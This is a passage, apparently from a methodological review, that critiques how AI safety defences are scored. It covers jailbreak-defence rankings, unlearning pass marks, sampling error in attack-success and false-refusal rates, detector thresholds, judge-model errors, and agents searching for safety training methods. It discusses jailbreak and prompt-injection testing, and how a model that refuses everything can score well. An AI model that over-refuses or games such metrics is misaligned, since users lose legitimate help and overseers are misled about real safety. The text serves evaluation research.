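On Qwen2.5, ASGuard comes first with 58.8 and SFT with 30% refusals second with 58.7. Such a narrow lead can't survive much reweighting. SFT moves ahead once the weight on ASR reduction goes from 0.50 to 0.51. It also moves ahead if ASR reduction becomes a proportion of the untreated model's ASR, like most of the other terms. Giving false refusals half the weight within R, instead of a third, has the opposite effect and widens ASGuard's lead:

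| Method on Qwen2.5 | Overall as published | ASR reduction as a proportion | False refusals at half of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASGuard | 58.8 | 79.5 | 53.7 |
| SFT, 30% refusals | 58.7 | 83.2 | 50.6 |
| Refusing every request | 58.8 | 83.3 | 50.5 |

The last row is a hypothetical model that refuses every request but keeps its MMLU score, which is realistic given how little MMLU the SFT model lost. It gets full marks for ASR, toxic prompts and MMLU, and loses only the false-refusal term, which is a sixth of the total. On Qwen2.5, it ties with ASGuard. On the other three models that Park and colleagues tested, it would beat every method in their table, so the score is a poor guide to usefulness. On Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the hypothetical model would score 54.3 and ASGuard 52.9.

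Dividing by the largest possible change also makes the exchange rate depend on the base model. One point of ASR counts as much as 2.6 points of false refusals on Qwen2.5, but only 0.9 points on Gemma-2-9B, which already refused 70.5% of the harmless prompts. Gemma also refused 96.7% of toxic prompts before treatment, so it could improve by only 3.3 points. One partial version of ASGuard lowered Gemma's toxic-prompt refusals to 91.9% and its MMLU score from 72.2 to 50.3. The drop in refusals lowered Overall by about 24 points, while the larger drop in MMLU lowered it by only about 5.

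Partly for this reason, a version of SFT has the highest Overall on Gemma (48.3), even though its MMLU fell to 43.1. Park and colleagues recognise the problem, calling SFT's result on Qwen2.5 a Pyrrhic victory and criticising the MMLU loss on Gemma. The raw numbers support their view that ASGuard is a better compromise than SFT on Qwen2.5, though ASGuard still refuses 70.5% of the harmless prompts. The Overall score adds little evidence for that view. Even their plotted Pareto front depends on the weights, because one of its two axes is R.

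### Equal weights in a survey of jailbreak defences

Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared 16 defences and an undefended system in a survey published in September 2026. They apply min–max normalisation to every metric and then average three scores equally:

- security, the average of the share of harmful prompts stopped, overall accuracy, and the share of harmless prompts accepted;
- utility, the quality of answers to harmless prompts;
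- efficiency, which for Qwen3.5-4B is 40% response time, 30% total tokens and 30% reasoning tokens.

False refusals affect the overall score more than the equal weights suggest. They count twice in the security score, because overall accuracy already includes them, and they also lower utility. As a result, Prompt Guard, which refused every harmless prompt, scores only 43.8 on Qwen and ranks third from last, so the formula passes the test that ASGuard's fails.

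The published tables give enough detail to recompute the scores. On Qwen, Self-Reminder, which adds a safety instruction to the prompt, leads with 86.8. These are the scores under two changes:

| Defence on Qwen3.5-4B | As published | Without SmoothLLM | Efficiency weight of 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Reminder | 86.8 | 84.5 | 84.4 |
| SafeProbing | 85.0 | 77.9 | 83.6 |
| No defence | 84.5 | 81.8 | 82.3 |
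| SafeDecoding | 84.5 | 84.5 | 85.6 |

SmoothLLM took 825 seconds per request, while no other method took more than 195. This stretched the time scale so much that SafeProbing's 141 seconds scored almost as well as Self-Reminder's 67. Nobody would have deployed SmoothLLM at that speed, yet removing it drops SafeProbing from second place to sixth. Self-Reminder stays first, but by less than 0.1 points.

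In the last column, security and utility each have a weight of 0.30. SafeDecoding, the fastest defence, moves into first place once the weight on efficiency reaches about 0.38, slightly more than the original third. An operator who pays for every second of computing could easily prefer that weight.

The choice of safety metric makes a larger difference on the other model, Llama-3.1-8B. Self-Eval comes first with 97.1 and the undefended system second with 96.5, even though Self-Eval let through 3.5% of harmful prompts and the undefended system only 2.5%, a difference of about two prompts. These were plain harmful requests, which Llama mostly refuses by itself. Mia and colleagues also measured nine jailbreak attacks but left the results out of the combined score. On average, those attacks succeeded 34.0% of the time with no defence, 17.8% with Self-Eval and 5.1% with SafeProbing.

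If the formula uses the jailbreak ASR instead of the plain-prompt ASR and is otherwise unchanged, SafeProbing ranks first with 95.5 and Self-Eval second with 92.9. The undefended system falls to seventh with 86.5. This ranking is much more useful than the published one for an operator who expects deliberate attacks. Mia and colleagues rightly advise readers to consider security, utility and cost together, but the undefended system's place near the top of their ranking depends heavily on testing plain requests.

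### CALIBURN's pass criteria

Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) use both a coarse score and a combined score in *CALIBURN*. Their unlearning method, also called CALIBURN, penalises a model most for the unwanted words it still predicts confidently, and requires no data on what the model should keep. A method passes on forgetting if it achieves more than 80% of an established method's effect, and on utility if the model's MMLU score falls by no more than 15%.

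Before any hazardous biology knowledge was removed, Zephyr-7B scored 63.7% on the biology test and 58.1% on MMLU. CALIBURN lowered these scores to 28.4% and 51.4%, and SimNPO, a variant of NPO, lowered them to 27.1% and 47.4%. Neither method dominates the other, because SimNPO lowered the biology score more and CALIBURN preserved more of the MMLU score. The model lost 11.6% of its original MMLU score with CALIBURN and 18.5% with SimNPO. If the limit on this loss is 15%, CALIBURN is the only method without extra data that passes both criteria. At a limit of 10%, none of these methods would pass, and at 20%, SimNPO would pass too.

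The result also depends on where the scale starts. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that guesses gets about 25%. If knowledge is measured from 25% instead of zero, CALIBURN lost 20.3% of the model's knowledge and would fail the 15% limit. Starting at 25% is reasonable because a model with that score has no useful knowledge left on the test. Under the published measure, that model would seem to keep 43% of its original score.

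Pass marks can also hide a difference between methods. On a similar test of knowledge about cyberattacks, where lower scores are better, CALIBURN scored 28.7% and kept an MMLU of 53.01%, while SatImp, another unlearning method, scored 29.8% and kept 52.99%. CALIBURN did slightly better on both measures, but both methods pass both criteria.

The ranking by ΔO, the combined score in the same paper, holds up better when the weights change. ΔO subtracts the points lost on MMLU from the points removed on the hazardous test, which gives CALIBURN 28.6 and SimNPO 25.9 for biology. CALIBURN stays ahead of the untouched model and every other method that uses no extra data as long as forgetting has between 16% and 76% of the total weight, so a reader who disagrees with the equal weights would probably still reach the same ranking. RMU with data on what to keep scores higher, at 30.9, in Yang and colleagues'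 table.

### When a combined score is fair

Combined scores are hard to avoid. An operator has to choose one setting or one mix of settings, a competition needs a winner, and an automatic search for good settings needs a number to maximise. Someone who picks a point by looking at two metrics has also weighed them, even without writing the weights down. A published formula at least lets others see the weights and dispute them.

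Operators can judge the weights most easily as an exchange rate in the original units, since "equal weights after normalisation" doesn't mean much to them. Moving from A at 5% to B at 20% lowers the ASR by 13 points and raises the FRR by 15, so B is the better of these two points only if one point of ASR is worth more than about 1.15 points of FRR. Researchers should also fix the endpoints of the scale, as they would a hypervolume's reference point, so that adding a method can't change the order of the others.

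Researchers should choose the formula, like the settings, before they see the results. They should then use it to pick each method's setting, because the result about dominating curves holds only if the comparison includes the better method's best setting. Scoring two trivial defences, one that blocks nothing and one that blocks everything, is also a useful check. If either does well, the formula needs changing.

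A good paper also reports how far the weights can move before the winner changes. *FinTrace* (2026), which tests how well 13 models use financial tools, averages nine metrics. Six of them form a family judged by a language model, so that family gets two-thirds of the weight, although no one chose that share. *FinTrace* therefore recomputed the ranking leaving out one metric at a time, and again giving each family equal weight. Equal family weights swapped only the models in eighth and ninth place. A similar check on ASGuard's score would have shown that its lead on Qwen2.5 holds at a weight of 0.50 but not at 0.51.

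## Sampling error and changes of test

The combined scores in the previous section treat every measured rate as exact. Researchers usually estimate an FRR from a few hundred harmless prompts, so the true FRRs differ a little even in a careful matched comparison.

### How guardrail error reaches the safety metric

Let a(f) be a filter's true ASR when its true FRR is f. The researcher wants a(g), the ASR at an FRR of exactly g, and picks the threshold at which the measured FRR is g. The true FRR at that threshold is g + e, where e is a sampling error. The true ASR there is roughly a(g) plus e times the slope of the trade-off curve, and measuring it on a limited number of attacks adds another error. The harmless prompts and the attacks are separate samples, so the two errors are independent and their variances add:

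Var(matched ASR) ≈ Var(ASR) + slope² × Var(FRR).

Take filter A at an FRR of 5%. With 500 harmless prompts, the standard error of the FRR is √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 500), or 0.975 points. With 200 attacks, the standard error of the ASR is 3.06 points. Between FRRs of 2% and 5%, A's ASR falls from 40% to 25%, a slope of 5 points of ASR per point of FRR. The combined standard error is

√(3.06² + 5² × 0.975²) ≈ 5.8 points.

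The guardrail contributes 72% of this variance, so an error bar based on the attacks alone (3.1 points) is far too short. Above 5%, where the slope is only 2, the same calculation gives 3.6 points. For filter C, whose curve is nearly flat, including the guardrail only increases the error bar from 2.7 to 2.8 points.

This can change a conclusion. A's ASR is 10 points below B's at an FRR of 5%. If both FRRs were exact, the standard error of that gap would be 4.6 points, and the gap would pass the usual test for significance. B's slope is also 5, and with the FRR errors included the standard error is 8.3 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. (This assumes that each filter has its own test prompts.)

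If every prompt takes the same resources to run, the most efficient ratio of harmless prompts to attacks for filter A is about 2.5 to 1. The 500 harmless prompts and 200 attacks already match that ratio, so adding only harmless prompts isn't the best way to reduce the error. Halving the error takes four times as many of both.

Real curves can be much steeper. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that look for jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training) in a model's internal activity. If the operator blocks whatever a detector flags, the detector's false alarms become false refusals. On Llama-2, a detector called MTK caught 11.4% of one family of attacks at an FRR of 5.4% and 100% at an FRR of 7.6%. The slope between these two points is 40, and the FRR had a standard error of about one percentage point, so the straight-line formula is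 useless here. One can say only that at an FRR of about 6%, the detector catches somewhere between a tenth of these attacks and all of them.

### Resampling prompts and training runs

The bootstrap works for curves of any shape. It treats the test set as a stand-in for all possible prompts:

1. Draw harmless prompts from the test set at random, with replacement, until there are as many as before. Do the same separately for the attacks.
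2. Set the thresholds again on the drawn harmless prompts, and compute the ASR at each FRR limit on the drawn attacks.
3. Repeat about 2,000 times, the number that Tehabsim and colleagues used.
4. At each limit, take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Setting the thresholds again in step 2 carries the guardrail error into the result. A bootstrap that keeps the original thresholds leaves it out.

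Prompts that are variants of each other should stay together in the draw. The 500 prompts in the attack family above make the same harmful request with different suffixes, so for a claim about harmful requests in general they are closer to one observation than to 500. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built a second set with 850 different requests. The detector caught 11.2% of them on Llama-2, so in this case the result from the narrow sample was not misleading.

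For a method that involves training, the researcher should draw training runs first and then prompts. In *Estimating the Operating Characteristics of Ensemble Methods* (2017), two random forests with identical settings had different ROC curves only because of random choices during training. A difference of that size between two methods with one run each would not be evidence that either is better. Most studies have three to five runs, and three runs allow only ten different samples of runs.

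When two methods face the same prompts, each bootstrap draw should use the same prompts for both. Suppose every attack that gets past filter A also gets past filter B. If we ignore error in the FRRs, this overlap lowers the standard error of the filters' 10-point gap from 4.6 points to 2.1. If the filters also refuse the same harmless prompts near the threshold, their FRR errors are equal, and these errors cancel because the filters' slopes are equal too. The gap is then 4.7 standard errors wide, compared with 1.2 when the tests are separate. The published rates are the same in both cases, so readers need the results for each prompt to know which case applies.

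### Averaging curves and drawing bands

Two common ways to average the ROC curves of several training runs are vertical averaging and threshold averaging. Vertical averaging fixes an FRR and averages the runs' catch rates at that FRR. Threshold averaging fixes a threshold and averages both the FRRs and the catch rates at that threshold.

Suppose two runs of filter A have the same trade-off curve, but at a threshold of 0.5 one has an FRR of 2% and an ASR of 40%, while the other has an FRR of 10% and an ASR of 15%. Threshold averaging gives an FRR of 6% and an ASR of 27.5%, whereas vertical averaging gives an ASR of 23% at the same FRR. Vertical averaging is right for an operator who will choose a new threshold for each trained filter, and threshold averaging is right for one who will keep the supplied threshold.

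The simplest band around a curve is a rectangle around one operating point. *Inference for ROC Curves Based on Estimated Predictive Indices* notes that this rectangle is easy to construct because the two error rates are independent. For 95% confidence in both rates together, each rate's interval needs about 97.5% confidence. Filter A's rectangle at its 5% setting runs from 2.8% to 7.2% in FRR and from 18.2% to 31.8% in ASR.

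A pointwise band has a 95% chance of containing the true curve at any one FRR, but a smaller chance of containing all of it. With four independent points, the chance that it contains the curve at all four is 81%. A simultaneous band is the right one for any statement about a whole curve, because it is wide enough to contain the whole curve 95% of the time. *Design-based causal inference for ROC curves* (2026) builds one by simulating random errors at a grid of points, with the correlations estimated from the data.

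Methods with several settings may have no common threshold to average over. Researchers in multi-objective optimisation use the empirical attainment function instead. For n runs with Pareto fronts F₁ to Fₙ, it is

α(z) = (number of fronts Fᵢ with a point that weakly dominates z) ÷ n.

If three of five runs reach an FRR of 5% and an ASR of 20% or better, α is 0.6 at that outcome. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Search-Based Software Engineering for Software Product Lines* (2014) defines the k% attainment surface as the line where α equals k/100. The 50% surface is a median curve, and the distance between the 25% and 75% surfaces shows how much the runs vary. *HW-GPT-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of language-model designs, uses the attainment function because plotting all the fronts together doesn't show this variation well. With five runs, α can take only six values. If all the runs share one test set,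 α also leaves out the sampling error in the prompts.

### When the data support a claim of dominance

To claim that A's curve dominates B's, researchers need evidence at every FRR in the stated range. They can test each point at the 5% level without correcting for the number of tests, because the claim requires every test to be significant. With 200 separate attacks per filter and FRRs treated as exact, A is significantly better than B in one-sided tests at FRRs of 2%, 5% and 10%, but not at 20%, where the gap is four points with a standard error of three. These results support dominance only at the three measured settings from 2% to 10%, and only if errors in the FRRs are ignored.

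It is hard to show that one operating point is "no worse" than another on the guardrail, because no test can prove two rates equal. Researchers have to choose a margin in advance, such as one percentage point of FRR, and show that the difference is smaller. Even if two filters both have a measured FRR of exactly 5%, ruling out a true difference of one point takes about 2,600 harmless prompts per filter when each is tested on different prompts.

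Researchers are more likely to make a false claim when they look for any point at which their method wins. Ten independent tests at the 5% level give at least one false win 40% of the time when the methods are equal. Neighbouring points on a curve share most of their data, so the true figure is lower but still above 5%. As with the 19 variants of DPO in the previous sections, a Bonferroni correction keeps the risk at 5%, and so does a simultaneous band.

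### Thresholds on a different set of prompts

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives a limit on how far a threshold can miss its target by chance. If a researcher sets it at an FRR of q on m harmless prompts, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true FRR is at most

q + √(ln(2/δ) ÷ 2m).

For a target of 5% and δ = 0.05, the bound is 11.1% with 500 prompts and 6.0% with 20,000. The bound is loose, but it needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed. It assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the calibration prompts (those used to set the threshold), and users' prompts often don't.

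Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds to give a 5% FRR on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, then applied them to ToxicChat, a set of real users' prompts. MTK's FRR on ToxicChat was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. They calculated that chance alone would rarely raise it above about 9%. Thresholds set on an equally small sample of ToxicChat prompts gave FRRs closer to 5%, so the increase was mainly due to the change in the kind of prompt.

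The shift was not the same for all detectors, which spoiled the match between them. These are their results on Llama-2, with the catch rate averaged over twelve families of attacks:

| Detector | FRR on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 77.5% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 62.0% | 48.8% |
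| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 34.3% | 25.2% |

With thresholds set on Dolly, the linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity) leads GradSafe by 18 points at a nominal FRR of 5% for both. With thresholds set on ToxicChat, their FRRs are 4.0% and 4.4%, and the lead shrinks to 0.8 points, so almost all of the probe's advantage came from refusing more real users.

Other studies found similar shifts. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a calibrated detector flagged none of 192 harmless replies from either of two models. That result makes a true rate above about 1.6% unlikely, yet on new task templates and source formats the detector flagged 15 of 192 replies from one model and 69 of 192 from the other. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026), the target rate was 5%, but the actual rate on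 a second benchmark was 16–17%. Converting the scores into better probability estimates didn't lower the rates, which were then 17–20%.

A detector's ability to rank prompts often carries over to a new domain better than its threshold does. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) moved a detector between 20 domains. The area under its ROC curve was at least 0.79 for every pair of domains. But a threshold set at 5% in one domain gave a median FRR of 7% in another, and 26–31% at the 95th percentile. An operator can therefore often keep the detector and set a new threshold on a sample of their own traffic.

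### Refusals on production traffic

Few developers publish refusal rates from real use, but Anthropic has done so for its constitutional classifiers, which are filters trained on synthetic examples generated from written rules. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two systems with very different thresholds. The prototype that human testers attacked refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. A later version, which guarded against requests about chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations, but its robustness results come from automated tests. The human testers' results and the 0.38-point increase therefore can't be combined to describe either system.

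Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, a web page about the same work, describes the 0.38-point increase (19 conversations out of 5,000) as not statistically significant. The paper's error bars treat each system's refusal rate as a separate sample. If both systems received the same conversations and the classifiers only added refusals, a paired test would leave almost no doubt that the increase, though small, is real.

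Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report production refusal rates for four systems. They set the thresholds of the older design and of a new "exchange classifier", which reads each answer together with its prompt, to give equal refusal rates of 0.1% on WildChat, a public set of conversations with chatbots. In production, the two systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% of queries. Both rates were lower than on WildChat this time, but they now differed by almost a factor of two. A two-stage version, with only its second stage set in this way, refused 0.036%, and the final system refused 0.050%.

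Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents the final figure as an 87% drop from the original system. That compares 0.05% with the earlier 0.38 points, which came from thresholds chosen under looser limits. The drop is about 32% when measured from the 0.073% of the older design with its threshold at 0.1%, and even this is approximate because the systems guarded different models. The web page also describes 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, while Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused. The difference hardly matters if nearly all traffic is harmless, because the FRR then can't be much above 0.05%.

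Low refusal rates take very large samples to estimate. If the true rate is 0.1%, 1,000 prompts yield one refusal on average, and reducing the standard error to a tenth of the rate takes about 100,000 prompts.

### Another judge

A judge model usually decides whether an attack succeeded, and its mistakes can differ between methods. If a is the true ASR, c the share of harmful answers that the judge recognises, and w the share of harmless answers that it wrongly counts as harmful, then

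measured ASR = ca + w(1 − a).

Suppose two defences both have a true ASR of 20%, and the judge recognises 90% of harmful answers from each. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of the harmless answers under one defence and 20% under the other, the measured ASRs are 22% and 34%. Adding more attacks to the test would only make this false difference look more certain.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers that one judge had scored as harmful. By its counts, people rated only 1,437 of these harmful, or 22%, although the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless. Four other judges did little better than chance on average. The sample makes them look worse than they would in ordinary use, because it leaves out the plain refusals that any judge gets right.

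The paper proposes multiplying each measured ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that really are harmful. This can reverse a ranking. A defence with a measured ASR of 30% and a precision of 50% gets a corrected ASR of 15%, while one with a measured ASR of 20% and a precision of 90% gets 18%. But the correction can't add the harmful answers that the judge missed, since nobody labelled those. Precision also has to be estimated separately for each attack and model. False positives add up for attacks that try many times. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, an attack that gets 100 independent harmless answers has a 63% chance of at least one false success.

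Using the same judge for every method removes only some judging errors. In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), four judges scored the same stored answers and gave different ASRs, partly because they disagreed about code that had the structure of an attack without the harmful content. The paper relies on differences between conditions for the same prompt under one judge, which removes the effect of that judge's general strictness. It doesn't remove errors that depend on the method, such as when a judge often misgrades the vague half-answers that one defence tends to produce. To correct for those errors, researchers need human labels for a sample of answers from every method, including answers the judge rated safe.

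### Another measure of the same thing

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two ASRs are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities. Those quantities depend on which harmful requests count, what the attacker may do, what counts as success, and how repeated attempts are combined. They liken a mismatch to a medical trial that compares three-year survival in one group with two-year survival in the other. Comparing a defence tested with one attempt per request to a rival tested with the best of fifty would be such a mismatch, even with a perfect judge.

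Where an attack enters can matter as much. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested models as agents with the attack placed either in the data they read or in the schemas that describe their tools. The order reversed for 35 of 78 pairs of models (44.9%, 95% interval 39.7% to 52.6%). Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half the pairs, so the first ranking is of very little use for predicting the second.

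How a study scores missing answers can also change its result. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested whether language models recognise toxins in sequence data. Claude Opus 4.8 declined to assess 76.4% of the toxins and 6.6% of the harmless sequences. Counting those refusals as warnings instead of leaving them out changes the measured detection rate by an order of magnitude.

In unlearning, Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, compared a measure of a model's outputs with a measure of its internal representations. They made an image classifier forget 100 of its 1,000 classes and took as the ideal a model retrained without them. The output score multiplies four terms, each equal to 1 minus the gap in accuracy from the retrained model. The representation score multiplies the similarity between the two models' internal features by 1 minus their gap in accuracy when a simple classifier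 uses those features on new datasets. Higher is better for both:

| Method | Output score | Representation score |
|---|---|---|
| DUCK | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Contrastive unlearning | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| SCAR | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| SCRUB | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Original model, nothing forgotten | 0.05 | 0.81 |

Fine-tuning, which continues training on the classes to keep, moves from sixth place to third. The last row shows the original model's scores, calculated by applying the two formulas to its published figures. That model has forgotten nothing, yet it ties with fine-tuning on the representation score, so the score rewards methods for changing very little. This may explain why fine-tuning moved up, so the new order is weak evidence that it forgets well.

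The internal comparison is still informative because it shows, unlike the output score, that every unlearned model was more similar to the original model than to the retrained one. Kim and colleagues also noticed that forgetting random classes barely changes even a retrained model's features, and they designed a harder test in which the forgotten classes resemble those in the new datasets. As the number of forgotten classes rose from 100 to 300 in that test, the representation scores of DUCK and pseudo-labelling fell clearly, while their output scores hardly changed.

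### Several guardrails at once

If an operator cares about several metrics, such as false refusals, general capability and response time, dominance is rarer because one method has to be no worse on all of them. If an independent coin toss decided which of two methods was better on each metric, one would dominate the other with probability 2^(1−d) for d metrics, or 50% for two metrics, 25% for three and 6% for five. Real metrics are often correlated, which makes dominance more common than this.

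Splitting a safety metric into parts has the same effect. MTK compares each prompt with a bank of reference prompts, and Tehabsim and colleagues replaced some of these with examples of an attack family that MTK had been missing. On Llama-3, the detection rate for that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. Neither version dominates the other, although the average over all twelve families rose from 72% to 75%. On Mistral, the same change lowered both rates, so the original version dominates there.

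A matched comparison extends to several guardrails if each has its own limit:

V(g₁, …, g_k) = the lowest ASR over all settings that meet every limit.

*Constitutional Classifiers* chose its thresholds this way, testing combinations for the input and output filters and keeping the one that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits. Refusals could rise by at most 0.5 points on multi-turn WildChat conversations and 5 points on OR-Bench, and could not exceed 5% on single WildChat queries. A method usually reaches one limit before the others, and its rival may reach a different one first. Both methods then meet the requirements, but their guardrail values differ, and the comparison ignores how far each method is below its other limits.

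Each added limit also brings its own sampling error. If a method truly meets three limits and has an independent 90% chance of passing each test, it passes all three only 73% of the time. Dividing a fixed number of harmless prompts among the three tests lowers that chance further.

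## Scoring AI agents that search for safety methods

An AI agent searching for safety methods proposes a way to train a model, runs the training, gets a score from an evaluation program and tries again. The score measures safety, and capability tests usually serve as the guardrail. The more attempts an agent makes, the more likely one of them is to pass a noisy guardrail test by luck, and agents can now make a great many attempts.

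In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic language model, search for safety methods. Five agents worked in parallel on each of ten alignment failures (kinds of unwanted behaviour) for up to 48 hours, sharing a survey of earlier research and a leaderboard of results. Each method could train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. Before training, a monitor model read the code and rejected methods that used test data or learned from a stronger model.

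The score was the "safety headroom closed", the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. A chart in the paper's first release, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gives the best result for each failure and the number of methods tried:

| Failure | Unwanted behaviour | Model trained | Methods | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the user's goal | Qwen3.5-2B | 44 | 96% |
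| Deception | States what it knows to be false | Gemma-2-2B | 163 | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data | Qwen3.5-2B | 151 | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | Phi-4-mini | 152 | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape the text | Olmo-3-7B | 170 | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or misuses personal information | Phi-4-mini | 209 | 57% |
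| Power seeking | Takes harmful actions for needless advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 162 | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B | 200 | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently without knowing | Olmo-3-7B | 188 | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to the user's stated belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 221 | 26% |

The counts add up to 1,660, slightly more than the 1,601 methods reported in the text, and Chen and colleagues don't explain the difference.

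### How the score works

Each failure has three to five safety benchmarks, scored so that 1 is perfect. For benchmark b,

closed(b) = (score − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline),

where the baseline is the untrained model's score. Going from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the headroom. The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions (for three benchmarks, the cube root of their product). Closing 80%, 50% and 10% gives 34%, although the ordinary average is 47%. If any benchmark stays at or below its baseline, the overall score is zero, so an agent can't win by improving one benchmark and neglecting the rest.

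Scoring on several benchmarks seems to matter. When Chen and colleagues scored a team on only one prompt-injection benchmark, the team's winning method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark, but −11.9% and 2.0% on the other two.

Dividing by the headroom also magnifies sampling error. The benchmarks have about 200 examples each, so a score of 0.8 has a standard error of 2.8 points. If the baseline is 0.6, that is 7% of the headroom, before counting the error in the baseline.

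### What the capability limit let through

The evaluator rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the untrained model's on any of three capability tests. The tests used 300 MMLU questions, 200 GSM8K math problems, and 200 prompts from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about things like format.

This rule is more lenient than a standard test of the difference between two accuracies, which would have a threshold of at most 9.8 points. At an accuracy of about 70% on 200 questions, each interval extends 6.4 points either way, so the intervals overlap unless accuracy drops by almost 13 points. Chen and colleagues put the rule's threshold at roughly 11 to 13 points.

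Some losses were close to the limit. IFEval accuracy fell for all ten winning methods, and for five of them (prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy violation and hallucination) it fell by 9.5 to 12 points. GSM8K accuracy fell by 10 points for reward hacking and 5 for social bias. MMLU accuracy held steady or rose for eight of the ten. By the standard test, any drop of 10 points or more is statistically significant. The agents got no credit for staying well inside the limit, so they had no reason to avoid such losses if accepting them improved safety.

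Chen and colleagues disclose all this, and write that the check "rules out a collapse" but does not establish that capability is unchanged. Their revised paper is more cautious than the first release. The first abstract described the agents as improving safety "while preserving general capability", and the revised one uses "largely preserving". The revised title drops "Reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterized failures. Anthropic wrote in its summary of the study that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", which the IFEval results contradict.

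### Tests hidden from the agents

For each failure, Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark in an account that the agents couldn't read. The method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases.

For each failure, they then took the leading method with the best hidden-benchmark score and tested it further. They audited the trained models with Petri, a tool in which a language model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour over several turns, and they applied the method to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The trained models were safer than the untrained ones in almost every Petri test, and the gains carried over to the larger models, which luck on the leaderboard can't explain. But the paper gives no capability scores for the larger models, so we don't know whether the methods made them less capable.

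Petri's results also suggest that ranking at the top of the leaderboard means less than the scores imply. On its scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5 for deception, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4, and the winner 5.7. For prompt injection, the corresponding scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods for each failure, too few to show whether the gains level off.

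### Agents against human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea and could not revise it after seeing results. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. For deception, the agents' method closed 82% of the headroom and the human idea closed 68%. The figures were 26% and 12% for sycophancy, and 67% and 10% for jailbreaks.

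The comparison did not hold capability loss equal. The paper reports how much capability the agents' winning methods lost, but for the human ideas it reports only whether they passed. A human idea that lowered IFEval accuracy by two points and an agent's method that lowered it by twelve would both count as passing. The only human idea for power seeking closed 23% of the headroom but failed the check. A gentler version might have passed, and an agent could have tried one after a rejection. The best human idea for deception included a fallback in case it failed the check: moving the trained parameters back towards the original ones, much as UWC does for unlearning.

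The agents also had many more attempts. The seven failures each had one to seven human ideas, while the agents' results are the best of 44 to 221 methods. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that taking the best of roughly 150 noisy scores biases the result upwards, and they don't treat the contest as a direct comparison. The hidden tests can't correct this bias, because the paper doesn't report how the human ideas did on them.

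Anthropic's summary makes the gap look even larger. For deception, it compares 85% for the agents with 20% for the humans. The 85% is an average of the best scores from several runs, each with many attempts, while the 20% is an average over six single ideas. Comparing best with best shrinks the gap from 65 points to 14.

Another experiment in the paper comes closer to equal effort. Chen and colleagues started each of 30 new runs from one human idea and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups reached similar scores, which suggests that much of the original gap came from repeated tuning. This doesn't prove that the ideas were equally good, because the agents were free to abandon the human idea.

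The published results don't show whether full trade-off curves would change the ranking. A larger capability loss and lucky selection could together explain the 14-point lead on deception, but they are less likely to explain the 57-point lead on jailbreaks. Mixing each trained model's parameters with the original model's in several proportions would give a curve for every method, human or automated, without new training.

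### Refusals in the larger runs

In a separate experiment, twelve agents spent a week trying to improve ten kinds of safety at once in a larger model, GLM-4-32B. Petri scored safety, and a judge model rated false refusals from 1 (none) to 10. The evaluator rejected any submission that refused measurably more than the untrained model.

The best accepted submission scored 21.6 for safety, with a refusal rating of 1.05. The highest-scoring rejected submission reached 48.0, with a rating of 1.87, so neither was better on both measures. Of the 73 rejections, 69 involved refusals. Chen and colleagues had 340 scored submissions, enough to plot safety against refusals, but they plotted safety in order of submission. An operator who would accept a refusal rating of 1.2 therefore can't see what safety scores were available at that rating.

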